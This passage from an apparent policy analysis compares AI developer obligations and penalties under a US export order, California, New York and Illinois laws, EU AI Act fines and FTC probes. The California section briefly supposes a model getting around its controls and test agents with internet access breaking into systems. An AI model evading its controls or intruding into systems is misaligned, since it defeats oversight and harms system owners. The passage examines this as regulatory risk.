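Such a threat encourages other developers to cooperate only if they think cooperation makes an order less likely. If the chance of an order is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss is about $25 million a year. A testing agreement that cut the chance to 2 per cent would save the developer about $15 million a year. Testing could even raise the chance if officials learn about weaknesses through it. There is no sign that this happened to Anthropic, but a cautious lawyer at another company might worry about it.

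The American order also differs from the EU's interim measures in that it did not rest on any safety duty. The Commission needs some grounds for thinking that the developer has broken the AI Act, but under the American order a developer could follow every rule that applied to it and still lose access to its market.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The states have written duties that a developer can read in advance. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of them to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

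- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

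The law also requires incident reports and protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking any of the four duties in the list. A developer's framework must also cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, so California avoids much of the European argument over models under test. If a developer's framework promised to keep test agents off the open internet and the developer gave them access anyway, the attorney general could act before an agent broke into anything.

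But the developer writes the framework, so it has the same reason to keep its promises vague as it has when advertising to customers. The state could reduce this problem by requiring the framework to be more specific.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A permanent office can use one year's reports to decide what to ask about in the next, which is harder for an attorney general's staff, who also have to enforce many other laws.

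Illinois's S.B. 315 goes further than either because it requires outside evaluation, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that the benefit will depend on who picks the evaluators, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their tests.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. As of December 2026, California does not seem to have fined anyone under S.B. 53, though the absence of fines is weak evidence that developers complied.

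### Maximum fines compared with revenue

European and American fines differ greatly for a large developer. The table compares the maximum fine for one violation with annual revenue at two companies, one at California's $500 million threshold and one with a hundred times that revenue. For simplicity, it treats one euro as one dollar.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
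|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU, 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% | 3% |

The larger company earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, $3 million in about half an hour, and the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion in 11 days. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to impose the same total.

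Suppose this company could save $5 million by skipping an evaluation that the law requires. California's fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, because the company would still be $4 million better off. The EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion, so in principle a one-in-300 chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. A more realistic fine would be much smaller, so the chance would have to be higher.

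The European limit on fines is weak when a company grows quickly, because it is based on the previous year's turnover. A developer whose revenue rises from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year faces a maximum fine of $300 million, or 0.6 per cent of its current revenue. The rule is harsher on developers that belong to large, established companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its limit would be around $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

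Small state fines can still have some effect, because a finding that a developer broke its own safety framework could put off customers and help people who are suing it. But the maximum fines in California and New York do little to deter a company that ignores its reputation.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the state lawsuit

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026) noted the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

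Two weeks later the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that it also asked for marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their models did.

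Both companies had already disclosed incidents and let CAISI test their models, but the FTC still investigated them. The disclosures did not necessarily prompt the investigation. Keith cites reports that it had been under way for months by October, so it may have begun before some of the disclosures.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order that forbids the conduct, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year, to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. For an AI developer, the later penalties that a first order makes possible might therefore matter more than the order's immediate cost. But seven years passed between Facebook's order and its fine, and frontier models change greatly in much less time.

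State officials have gone further than the FTC. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, Engadget reported. Such laws often set a small penalty per violation, but the total can be large if a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation. California's law on unfair business practices, for example, allows $2,500 per violation, so a practice that affected a million customers could in theory bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. A court would be unlikely to award that much, but developers may still face a greater legal risk from older consumer laws than from new AI safety laws.

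### The regimes side by side

The table leaves out testing agreements with CAISI and the White House Accord, since neither carries a legal penalty.

| Regime | Required before harm | What triggers enforcement | Maximum penalty | Credit for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and a training-data summary; for the most advanced models, assessing and reducing serious risks | A breach of these duties, or failure to answer a request or give access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn | The Commission must consider commitments in the code or under Article 93, but no discount is fixed |
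| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No safety duty | A national-security concern | Loss of access for all foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to disable two models completely | None promised, though the government withdrew the order after work on security |
| California S.B. 53 | A published framework that the developer follows, and a report on each new model | A missing document or incident report, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | No fixed discount; the penalty depends on severity |
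| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework | A missing report or a false statement | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No fixed discount |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | A safety framework and outside evaluation | A breach of these duties | Penalties that the attorney general seeks in court | No fixed discount |
| FTC | Truthful claims to customers | An unfair or deceptive practice | Usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it, with no fixed overall limit | Possible in a settlement, but not promised |
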